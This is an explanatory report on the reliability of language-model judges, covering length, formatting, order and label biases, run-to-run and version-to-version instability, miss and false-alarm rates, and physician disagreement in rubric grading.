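Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, uses pairs of equally good answers, where the right verdict is always a tie:

bias score = share of verdicts for the answer with the feature − share for the answer without it.

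A judge that picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, the shorter in 10 and a tie in 10 has a length bias of 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4. The study, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, tested five judges between April and June 2025. With a plain prompt, their scores were:

| Judge | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
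| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

### Formatting

Each pair in the formatting test had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik showed every pair in both orders, so a preference for the first answer can't explain the scores. Formatting had the largest effect on every judge except Llama, which was slightly more sensitive to length.

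A formatted answer might be easier to read, in which case preferring it isn't a bias. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time and GPT-4o 53%. Two readers are a very small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but that doesn't explain the wide gap for the Gemini models. The model judges' preference for markdown was strongest for maths and factual questions, where Claude Sonnet 4 always chose it, and weakest for creative writing, where Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose. Structure probably helps readers of technical answers somewhat, so part of the score may reflect quality.

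The shop could remove the markdown from every answer before grading, as Soumik recommends for comparisons between models. If layout matters to customers, the shop can grade it separately.

### Length

Soumik's length test compared answers averaging 64 words with expanded versions averaging 178, which elaborated on them but added no new facts. Three judges preferred the longer versions. Claude scored −0.12, a net preference for the shorter answer in only six of 50 pairs, which is weak evidence that it favours brevity.

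A second test compared complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, and the judges correctly preferred the complete version 88–100% of the time. All five judges can recognise missing content, but three also reward padding.

Zhou and colleagues found a more consistent preference for length. The table shows how often each added advantage turned a correct verdict into a wrong one:

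| Judge | Longer | Better formatted | Cites an authority | More assertive | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 45.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 28.2% | 35.3% | 52.8% |

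The two studies tested different models, and in JudgeBiasBench the longer answer is also the worse one. Their results are compatible. Length bias is common but varies greatly, so a team can't infer its own judge's bias from an average.

These rates also include some changes due to chance, because a judge with no clear preference within a pair may switch its verdict at random. The rates count only changes from right to wrong. Across all 12 biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. The rates therefore exaggerate the bias of stronger judges much more than that of weaker ones.

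A filtering step may have the opposite effect. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard rewritten pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better. This removes faulty rewrites, but also pairs that Gemini misjudged and other judges might have misjudged too.

### Order

A judge comparing two answers may favour the one it reads first. Because of this, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 every pair in both orders in their 2023 study. Soumik reports that the problem has almost disappeared. When given two identical answers, none of the five judges tested had a position bias above 0.04.

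Identical answers are an easy test, though, because a tie is the obvious verdict. Order matters more when the answers differ. In JudgeBiasBench, moving the better answer from first place to second reversed 8–10% of the three strongest judges' correct verdicts and nearly half of Qwen3 8B's. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared good answers to 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini usually chose the first answer on 21 of them. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

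Soumik's results on real answers also suggest that the order of the answers still matters. When GPT-4o judged 400 pairs from MT-bench once, it declared a tie in 4% of them. When it judged each pair in both orders and Soumik counted every disagreement as a tie, the share of ties rose to 21%. Some of those disagreements would have occurred even without changing the order. Still, checking both orders is worthwhile even when a judge shows almost no position bias on identical answers.

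### Confidence, authority and labels

"Undoubtedly, you have 60 days" sounds more confident than "You have 60 days" but is no more correct. In JudgeBiasBench, adding such wording to the worse answer reversed 6–12% of the correct verdicts of the four strongest general models in the table, and citing an authority reversed 3–11%. Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to grade text, had much higher reversal rates of 68.4% for confidence and 62.5% for authority. Its size doesn't fully explain this, because Qwen3 8B is about as large and had much lower rates. Training a model to judge can evidently make it rely more on superficial signs of quality.

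A judge's choice can also depend on what it is told about an answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels, such as "new (2025)" and "old (1950)", to the answers in 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, then swapped the labels. On the factual pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the "new" label than when it had the "old" one. On the creative pairs, the difference was 16 points for GPT-4o and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku.

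A date can be relevant to a factual explanation, since one from 1950 could be out of date, but that reason is much weaker for a story. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the dates on either set. Those from Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned them in about half of the factual cases but almost never in the creative ones, and the preference remained even when they did. An engineer reading a judge's explanations would therefore miss most of this bias. The shop can avoid it by omitting from the prompt anything the judge doesn't need, such as which version of the assistant wrote the answer.

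Some apparent biases are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues added statements such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the start of the better answer, and o4-mini reversed 18.9% and 25.5% of its correct verdicts, respectively. This could be prejudice, or the judge could be penalising an irrelevant opening sentence. Text written to influence a judge can also succeed.

### When one criterion colours another

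The halo effect is the tendency for a general impression to affect scores on separate criteria. A judge that scores accuracy and tone together might give the answer "60 days" a higher accuracy score when it is warm and well written than when it is blunt.

High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect, because good answers are often good in several ways at once. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found correlations above 0.93 between criteria that were supposed to be distinct. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, uses methods from educational testing to separate a halo from real quality. In that study, 12 judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on five criteria. A statistical model estimated the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each criterion. Sunkavalli then measured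 how strongly the unexplained parts of the scores were correlated. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether people show less halo than model judges. The planned comparison suggested that judges had at least as much halo as trained human raters, but it compared scores on different essays and criteria. When judges and two people scored the same English essays on the same criteria, no judge showed more halo than the person who showed the most.

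Scoring each criterion in a separate call is a fairly effective remedy. When six of the cheaper judges did this, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved.

A related reason to separate pass/fail rules is that judges can miss violations when they check many rules at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had judges check answers against one rule at a time and then against the whole set. In one case, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested a few weeks' trial. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57 rules together. When verdicts were inconsistent, judges were nearly always more lenient with the whole set, and the inconsistency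 grew with the number of rules. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did.

Separate calls cost more, and false alarms can accumulate. If five independent checks each wrongly flag 2% of good answers, together they will flag almost 10%. When a single-rule check and the combined check disagree, that shows only that one of them is wrong. A team needs human labels to find out whether the single-rule check is too strict or the combined check too lenient.

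### Remedies for comparisons

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, counting the plain prompt as one. The main results cover four remedies:

- **Swapping the order.** The judge sees the pair as A and B, then as B and A. A program translates the second verdict back to the original labels, keeps the result if both verdicts agree and otherwise records a tie.
- **A rubric.** The judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5, then gives a separate overall verdict.
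- **Reasoning first.** The judge must analyse the answers step by step before it gives a verdict.
- **The combination.** The judge uses the rubric and reasons first, and does so in both orders.

The table shows how often verdicts matched the human labels on two sets. MT-bench contains ordinary answers, and LLMBar contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

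| Judge | MT-bench, plain | MT-bench, combination | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combination | LLMBar, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% | 83.5% |

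Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper of the two Gemini models, had the best result on MT-bench, with a kappa of 0.549. It cost about $0.001 per evaluation, compared with $0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4 with the same combination. The difference in agreement, 71.0% against 69.5%, is well within the margin of error, so the evidence supports choosing Flash for its price but not for greater accuracy.

The combination's success also depends on how often people labelled pairs in the test set as ties. They called 24% of the MT-bench pairs ties, but Flash with the plain prompt called only 4% ties. Swapping the order produces more ties, some of which will match the human labels. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is a mistake, and swapping alone lowered the agreement of all five judges by between 1.5 and 11 percentage points. Claude's improvement on MT-bench has a different cause, because the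 combination halved its share of ties. More than half of Claude's gain came from reasoning before judging.

Higher agreement didn't mean less bias. Under the combination, the preference for padded answers rose from 0.24 to 0.36 in Flash, from 0.44 to 0.56 in Llama, and from almost neutral to 0.28 in GPT-4o. Claude's slight preference for short answers became a slight preference for long ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, from 0.40 to 0.32. Reasoning before judging reduced Claude's formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49, but under the combination it was 0.73. Swapping the order of the answers can't be expected to remove either bias, because an answer's length and formatting are the same in both positions.

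A source text or reference answer helps a judge catch factual errors, as Krumdick and colleagues' experiments showed. A judge with the policy page has a reason to reject "Undoubtedly, you have 60 days", however confident it sounds. But the page doesn't help the judge choose between two correct answers that differ only in layout.

The judge grades the shop's live traffic one answer at a time, so there is no order to swap. Length and formatting could still affect borderline grades. To test for this, the shop can add padding or bullet points to answers its staff have already graded, without changing the facts, and count how many of the judge's verdicts change.

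### Verdicts that change between runs

A judge can give different verdicts on exactly the same answers because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each of the 29 pairs 50 times and calculated a flip rate:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs).

If a judge prefers one answer in 43 of 50 runs, the flip rate is 14%. The average flip rate was 13.6%, and the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Most verdicts were fairly stable, but 28% of the questions had flip rates above 20%.

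Yagubyan made the test hard on purpose by choosing pairs of similar quality, which the judges scored at about 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so some of the flips may reflect position bias. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. Sunkavalli's essay scores were steadier. Nine of the 12 judges needed only one run to reach the study's standard of consistency, and the other three needed two.

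The usual remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's test, it took an average of 11 runs to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. But a majority vote only reinforces the verdict the judge already tends to give, whether right or wrong. The majority of 11 independent runs is right about 92% of the time if each run has a 70% chance of being right, but only about 8% of the time if each has a 30% chance.

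Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but didn't bring them up to human accuracy. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than two trained raters were from each other. Repeating a prompt also can't show whether its wording matters. When Yagubyan rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. *The Stability Trap* (2026) adds that a judge may repeat a verdict while giving inconsistent reasons for it, so a stable verdict doesn't establish that the judge is reliable.

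Google recommended checking for such variation in October 2026, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. It advised teams to score the same output several times and treat large swings as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. It also advised them to compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as kappa. Finally, it recommended using several evaluators, each scoring one criterion, and running at least two different models on the same output.

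Results from Sunkavalli and from Liao and colleagues support giving each evaluator one criterion. The case for adding a second model to catch bias is weaker. Disagreement between two models is a useful warning, but four of Soumik's five judges, from three companies, strongly favoured markdown. Any two of those four would often agree on the better-formatted answer simply because of its formatting.

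### Verdicts that change with the model

Suppliers regularly replace their models, and a team may not notice. Programs often request a model by an alias, a name that the supplier can redirect to a newer version. Soumik used aliases for GPT-4o and both Gemini models, so nobody can be sure of repeating those tests on the same versions.

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, which are scored out of 1,000. All five changes moved the average score by more than chance would explain:

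| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' average score would drop by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. But newer versions weren't consistently stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found the same when they compared old and new versions of three open models on machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient, while the new Gemma was clearly stricter only on a small set of test proposals.

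The average score can hide a worse fault. After an update from version 3.1 to 3.2, Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of those previously ranked in the top 30% dropped out of it. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading them might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the fault didn't appear when the same model scored code reviews.

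Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as

score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*),

where *z* is the judge's assessment on each criterion, *w* is the weight of each criterion, *b* is its general leniency and *g* converts the result to the scoring scale. An update can change any of the last three, and each change needs a different response:

| What changes | What the team sees | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency, *b* | All scores shift, but the ranking stays the same | Adjust the scores or the threshold |
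| Weights, *w* | Some answers change places | Grade the old answers again with the new judge |
| Conversion, *g* | Most answers get almost the same score | Don't use the new judge with this prompt |

To tell these apart, the researchers propose about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before the new judge grades anything important. The team first checks whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the ranking has changed more than it does between two runs of the old version, and finally whether the average has moved.

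A smaller check can detect a simple shift. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of Sunkavalli's five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, would have taken about 100 essays. The shop could keep a similar set of answers and grade it every week, which would also reveal unannounced updates. Requesting a fixed version instead of an alias helps, but only while the supplier keeps that version available. Sunkavalli, for example, lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

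Even an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people when users, policies or the mix of cases changes, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. If the shop starts selling gift cards, its judge will have to grade answers about gift card refunds, which its prompt wasn't written for. The weekly set won't show this because it contains no questions about gift cards. To detect the drift, the shop would need its staff to label some recent answers and compare those labels with the judge's verdicts.

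## How often judges are wrong, and why agreement figures hide it

The percentage of answers on which a judge agrees with the shop's staff can hide the judge's mistakes. If the staff label more than 90% of answers as good, a judge that marks every answer good will agree with them more than 90% of the time. Real judges often miss most of the bad answers.

### Fourteen judges and 366 student programs

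In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models each corrected every program and wrote comments on the mistakes. The same 14 models then judged all the comments, including their own. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on five of those six sets. They counted a comment as valid if it identified a mistake, suggested better code or just explained the program, and as invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that wasn't there.

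Only about 7.5% of the labelled comments were invalid (453 of 5,973). Judges typically rejected less than 4% of the valid comments but accepted more than 75% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the smallest share of invalid comments, 46.5%, but also rejected the largest share of valid ones, 16.2%.

The table below applies these rates to 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid. The typical judge has a miss rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 4%.

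| Judge | Invalid comments caught, of 75 | Valid comments flagged, of 925 | Agreement with experts | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything unread | 0 | 0 | 92.5% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Typical judge | 19 | 37 | 90.7% | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 150 | 81.5% | 0.22 | 0.69 |

Gemini catches the most bad items but has the lowest agreement score, while a judge that reads nothing has the highest. Kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, gives the judge that reads nothing a low score but rates the other two about equally. Gemini scores highest on balanced accuracy, which gives bad and good items equal weight. But it raises 113 more false alarms than the other judge to catch 21 more bad items, and a team might reasonably decide that the extra catches aren't worth it.

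Part of the leniency may come from the prompt. Jain and colleagues gave the judges a worked example whose verdict was "valid". Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested how such examples affect Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old judge. They had it grade the same 200 answers to questions about videos and changed only the four graded examples in its prompt. The judge missed 38% of the answers that people had rejected when three of the four examples were rejections, and 76% when three were acceptances. The second set of examples also covered a different mix of questions, which may explain part of the difference. On a second dataset, acceptances again made the judge much more lenient, while rejections left its overall pass rate close to the human one.

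### Estimating a model's quality from lenient verdicts

Jain and colleagues wanted to help developers choose between models, so they also tested how well judges could estimate the share of a model's comments that were valid. For this purpose, misses and false alarms partly cancel out. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*,

share flagged = *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*.

Suppose the typical judge grades two shop assistants, one wrong 2% of the time and the other 20%. It flags 4.4% of the first assistant's answers and 8.2% of the second's, so a real difference of 18 points shrinks to 3.8. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that a judge with the same error rates on both models always multiplies the real difference by 1 − *m* − *f*, which is 0.21 here.

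Jain and colleagues compared several ways of combining the 14 judges:

| Method | Error in the estimated share of valid comments |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | up to 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | up to 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | up to 4.8 points |
| Veto by any four judges, after the same repair | up to 2.8 points |
| Regression fitted to human labels for five models | 1.2 points |

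The worst single judge was too harsh. It rated 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments as valid, while the experts rated 92.8% as valid. The majority vote did badly at first because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, often after a judge had misquoted the comment or used the wrong format. A comment needed eight "valid" votes to pass, so every missing verdict counted against it. Using a program to match misquoted comments and standardise labels reduced the missing share to 3.5%.

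A majority vote works poorly when most judges miss most of the bad comments, and letting a minority of judges veto a comment helps. Suppose 14 judges each catch 25% of the bad comments and wrongly flag 4% of the good ones, independently of each other. If rejecting a comment takes seven flags, enough to prevent a majority for "valid", the judges would reject only 4% of the bad comments. If it takes four, they would reject 48% of the bad comments and only 0.2% of the good ones.

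The real judges weren't independent. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14. The majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. The veto caught 30.9% but wrongly flagged 4.5% of the valid ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also attributes the failure of its own majority votes to judges making the same mistakes.

So the veto estimated a model's quality well but missed 69% of the invalid comments. Across all the labelled comments, it made about 313 misses and 248 false alarms, which nearly cancel out in the estimate. A team could use that estimate to compare models but not to identify the bad comments. The researchers also needed the human labels to find the best number of votes, which was four. On held-out data with the missing verdicts left in, the veto's largest error was 4.4 points.

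When 14 models judge 14 models, they produce 196 pass rates. The regression estimates the 42 numbers that best fit those rates: each model's share of valid comments and each judge's two error rates. The pass rates alone aren't enough to determine these numbers, because a lenient judge grading a poor model can produce the same pass rate as an accurate judge grading a good one. Without human labels, the error was 15.8 points, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from values known from the labels, with the heaviest weight on how often each judge catches bad comments.

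With labels for one model, the regression matched the best vote, and with labels for five, its error fell to 1.2 points. That figure is an average over the six ways of fitting on five models and testing on the sixth, whereas the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six errors. The regression still did better, because with four or more labelled models, even its worst choice of models beat the best vote. But labelling five models means labelling roughly 5,000 comments.

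The method also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model it grades. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found otherwise for judges of coding agents, which are models that repair software. The judges passed more of an agent's failed repairs the more capable the agent was. When Li used error rates measured on old versions of agents to correct the judges' scores for new versions, the correction increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li's correction was simpler than Jain and colleagues' regression, but both rely on the same assumption. If the shop upgrades its assistant, the judge may miss a larger share of the assistant's mistakes than before.

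### Other tasks and newer judges

Jain and colleagues studied a single task, and newer models have replaced all their judges. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had already found leniency on a much easier task. In their *Judging the Judges*, which predates Soumik's paper of the same title, models graded answers to 400 trivia questions with the correct answers in the prompt. People agreed almost perfectly on how to grade these answers. Some judges that agreed with people more than 90% of the time still gave models scores more than 10 points away from the human ones. This happens when the errors mostly go one way. For example, 10 wrong passes in 100 answers raise the score by 10 points, while five wrong passes and five wrong rejections leave it unchanged.

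Thakur and colleagues estimated how often each judge would say "correct" when it wasn't applying the criteria properly. Their estimates were 69% for GPT-4 Turbo, 90% for Llama 3 70B and only 19% for JudgeLM, a small model trained for judging. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of incomplete answers.

Li's study gives miss rates for more recent judges. They read a description of a software fault and a proposed repair, without running the code, and the project's own tests determined whether the repair worked. The table shows median rates:

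| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |

Tests can misjudge a repair, so some of these errors may not be real. Still, the pattern resembles Jain and colleagues' results, and the judge with the fewest misses again has the most false alarms.

Judges that have the correct answer can be too strict instead. The human check in *Beyond Case Law* covers answers to questions about statutes, for which official answers exist. People and the judge both passed 61.2% of the answers and both failed 27.1%. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% and wrongly passed 0.9%, so its false alarm rate was 15% and its miss rate about 3%. It agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, slightly less often than the typical judge of student feedback, whose miss rate is 75%.

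Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten judges, most of them released in 2026, on 600 answers to very difficult exam questions. The judges were given the correct answers and graded correctly 96.5% of the time on average, or about 21 errors each. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the errors were incorrect answers marked as correct. With detailed instructions and examples, that share fell to 52%, although accuracy hardly changed.

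The choice of judge mattered even more. Under every prompt, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong passes, possibly because another Gemini model had written the answers. The accuracy figures are probably too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the judges' verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed. A mistake that nearly all the set-ups made would therefore count as correct.

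Leniency also depends on the subject. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the Claude and Gemini judges wrongly failed more than three items for every one they wrongly passed. GPT-5.4's errors were more balanced, at 1.3 to one, so the researchers chose it even though Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher kappa, 0.726 against 0.715. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether answers respect human rights, the Grok, Gemini and Fanar judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. A team therefore can't use a judge's name, or its results on another task, to predict which way it will err.

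### Consistent judges can still be biased

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges from nine providers, some released as late as March 2026. The judges chose the better answer in each pair from three test sets. MT-bench records which answer people preferred, JudgeBench has objectively correct answers, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The study used about 541,000 verdicts to measure agreement with the labels, consistency between repeated runs and the effect of answer order.

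Every judge's raw agreement was higher than its kappa, by an average of 38.6 points on MT-bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on MT-bench, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. Some gap is inevitable because kappa is always lower than agreement unless agreement is perfect. The size of the MT-bench gap also seems to depend on ties, which the agreement figure excludes and kappa apparently includes.

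If three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 corresponds to about 67% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 with ties included. So ties probably account for about half of Gemini's 34-point gap between agreement and kappa, and chance for the rest.

Results on one test set were a poor guide to results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-bench but dropped 14 or 15 places on JudgeBench (the paper gives both figures), while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. A judge that is good at predicting which answer people prefer may still be poor at identifying the correct one. The changes in rank are exaggerated, though, because kappas on MT-bench range only from 0.376 to 0.511, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, so tiny differences decide the MT-bench order.

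Norman and colleagues also describe a "consistency–bias paradox", in which a judge repeats its verdicts almost perfectly but favours one position. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for consistency between runs, where 1 is perfect, but it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each half the time. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-bench pairs and 37% of the JudgeBench pairs.

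Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder version of the problem, with a consistency of 0.988 and one position chosen about 62% of the time. Soumik had tested the same model with identical answers and found almost no position bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as consistent as these two, and changed only 2–4% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. The researchers switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that have it, so those models may do better in normal use.

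### What to report instead

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa as the main figure. Kappa is better than raw agreement, but it also changes with the base rate. The judge that graded the shop's 10,000 answers missed 25% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones. Its kappa was 0.34 when 2% of the answers were bad. With the same error rates, its kappa would be 0.70 if half of them were bad.

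Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the base rate. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 answers are violations. Judge A misses 20 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B misses 36 and raises 69. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. A is the better choice for comparing models because it preserves more of the real difference between them. As a live filter, A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

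A team can't make that choice from a single number, so it should report the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, with the counts behind them. The shop might report that its judge missed 20 of 80 bad answers and wrongly flagged 16 of 320 good ones. That is a miss rate of 25% (95% confidence interval about 17% to 35%) and a false alarm rate of 5% (3% to 8%). The report should also give the number of answers for which the judge returned no usable verdict and the base rate of bad answers in live traffic, which determines how many flags will be correct. Given Li's results, the shop should measure both rates again whenever it changes the assistant.

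The number of bad answers in the labelled set limits how precisely the shop can measure the miss rate. A random sample of 400 answers from an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time would contain only about eight bad ones. If the judge missed two of those, the estimate would again be 25%, but the interval would run from about 7% to 59%. Finding 80 bad answers by random sampling would take about 4,000 labels.

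## Expert review and the correction of automated scores

To measure its judge's miss rate, the shop would need 4,000 labels from people who know its policies. Experts do three jobs in an evaluation. They label outputs, decide what counts as a good answer, and rule on cases where the labels conflict.

HealthBench is OpenAI's 2025 test of models on medical conversations. According to the National Law Review's *HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 26 specialties helped define the criteria, wrote the rubrics and compared a model grader's judgments with human ones. The 5,000 conversations come with more than 48,000 criteria, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* documentation. Once physicians have written a rubric, a model can use it to grade any number of answers.

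In the shop, the returns manager could write the rubric and settle disagreements between two members of staff who label the answers. Both of the manager's tasks require authority over the policy, because a labeller who decides alone whether customers can return gift cards has in effect made a new rule.

### Criteria change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who build products on language models as they wrote automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, describe each name in a sentence and leave out hashtags. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, used GPT-4 to suggest criteria and write several versions of a check for each, either as code or as a judge prompt. Meanwhile, the participants graded outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then picked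 the version of each check that caught the most outputs graded bad without failing too many graded good.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. Others kept a criterion but changed its meaning. Two of them first failed any output with a name that wasn't a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

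Two participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while the other wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same program, which searched for the # character, so it matched only one person's grades. More grades wouldn't have helped, because all the candidate programs were based on the same interpretation of the rule.

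One participant twice gave failing grades to outputs they thought were acceptable, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A model judge tuned to such labels would follow a rule the participant no longer believes in.

The participants had at most 40 minutes with a task that most of them hadn't chosen, so people who have applied the same policy for years may drift less. But a new assistant can still make mistakes that nobody at the shop has seen before. The shop's staff should therefore read a few dozen answers and write the rubric before they start on the labels used for measurement. If the rubric changes halfway through 400 labels, someone has to regrade the first 200.

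### How often experts disagree

Experts can disagree even when they use a fixed rubric. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, each on whether an answer met one criterion. Most of the 29,511 cases had two graders, and graders disagreed on 22.5% of them all. Physicians passed 77% of answers, so two physicians passing answers at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. If every case had exactly two graders, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be about 0.36.

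Experts disagree in medical diagnosis as well as in grading chatbots. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance on breast biopsies, but only 48% on borderline abnormalities. In trials of psychiatric diagnosis, kappa for major depression was 0.28.

Differences in how strict or lenient individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the HealthBench verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case and on how particular physicians reacted to it. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. A team whose experts disagree therefore can't expect to reduce the disagreement much by replacing the harshest one.

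The researchers also couldn't predict which cases would split the physicians. A model using features such as answer length had an AUROC of 0.58, and one using embeddings had 0.485, where guessing gives 0.5. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on those in between. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because graders can't be unanimous about an answer that only half of them pass.

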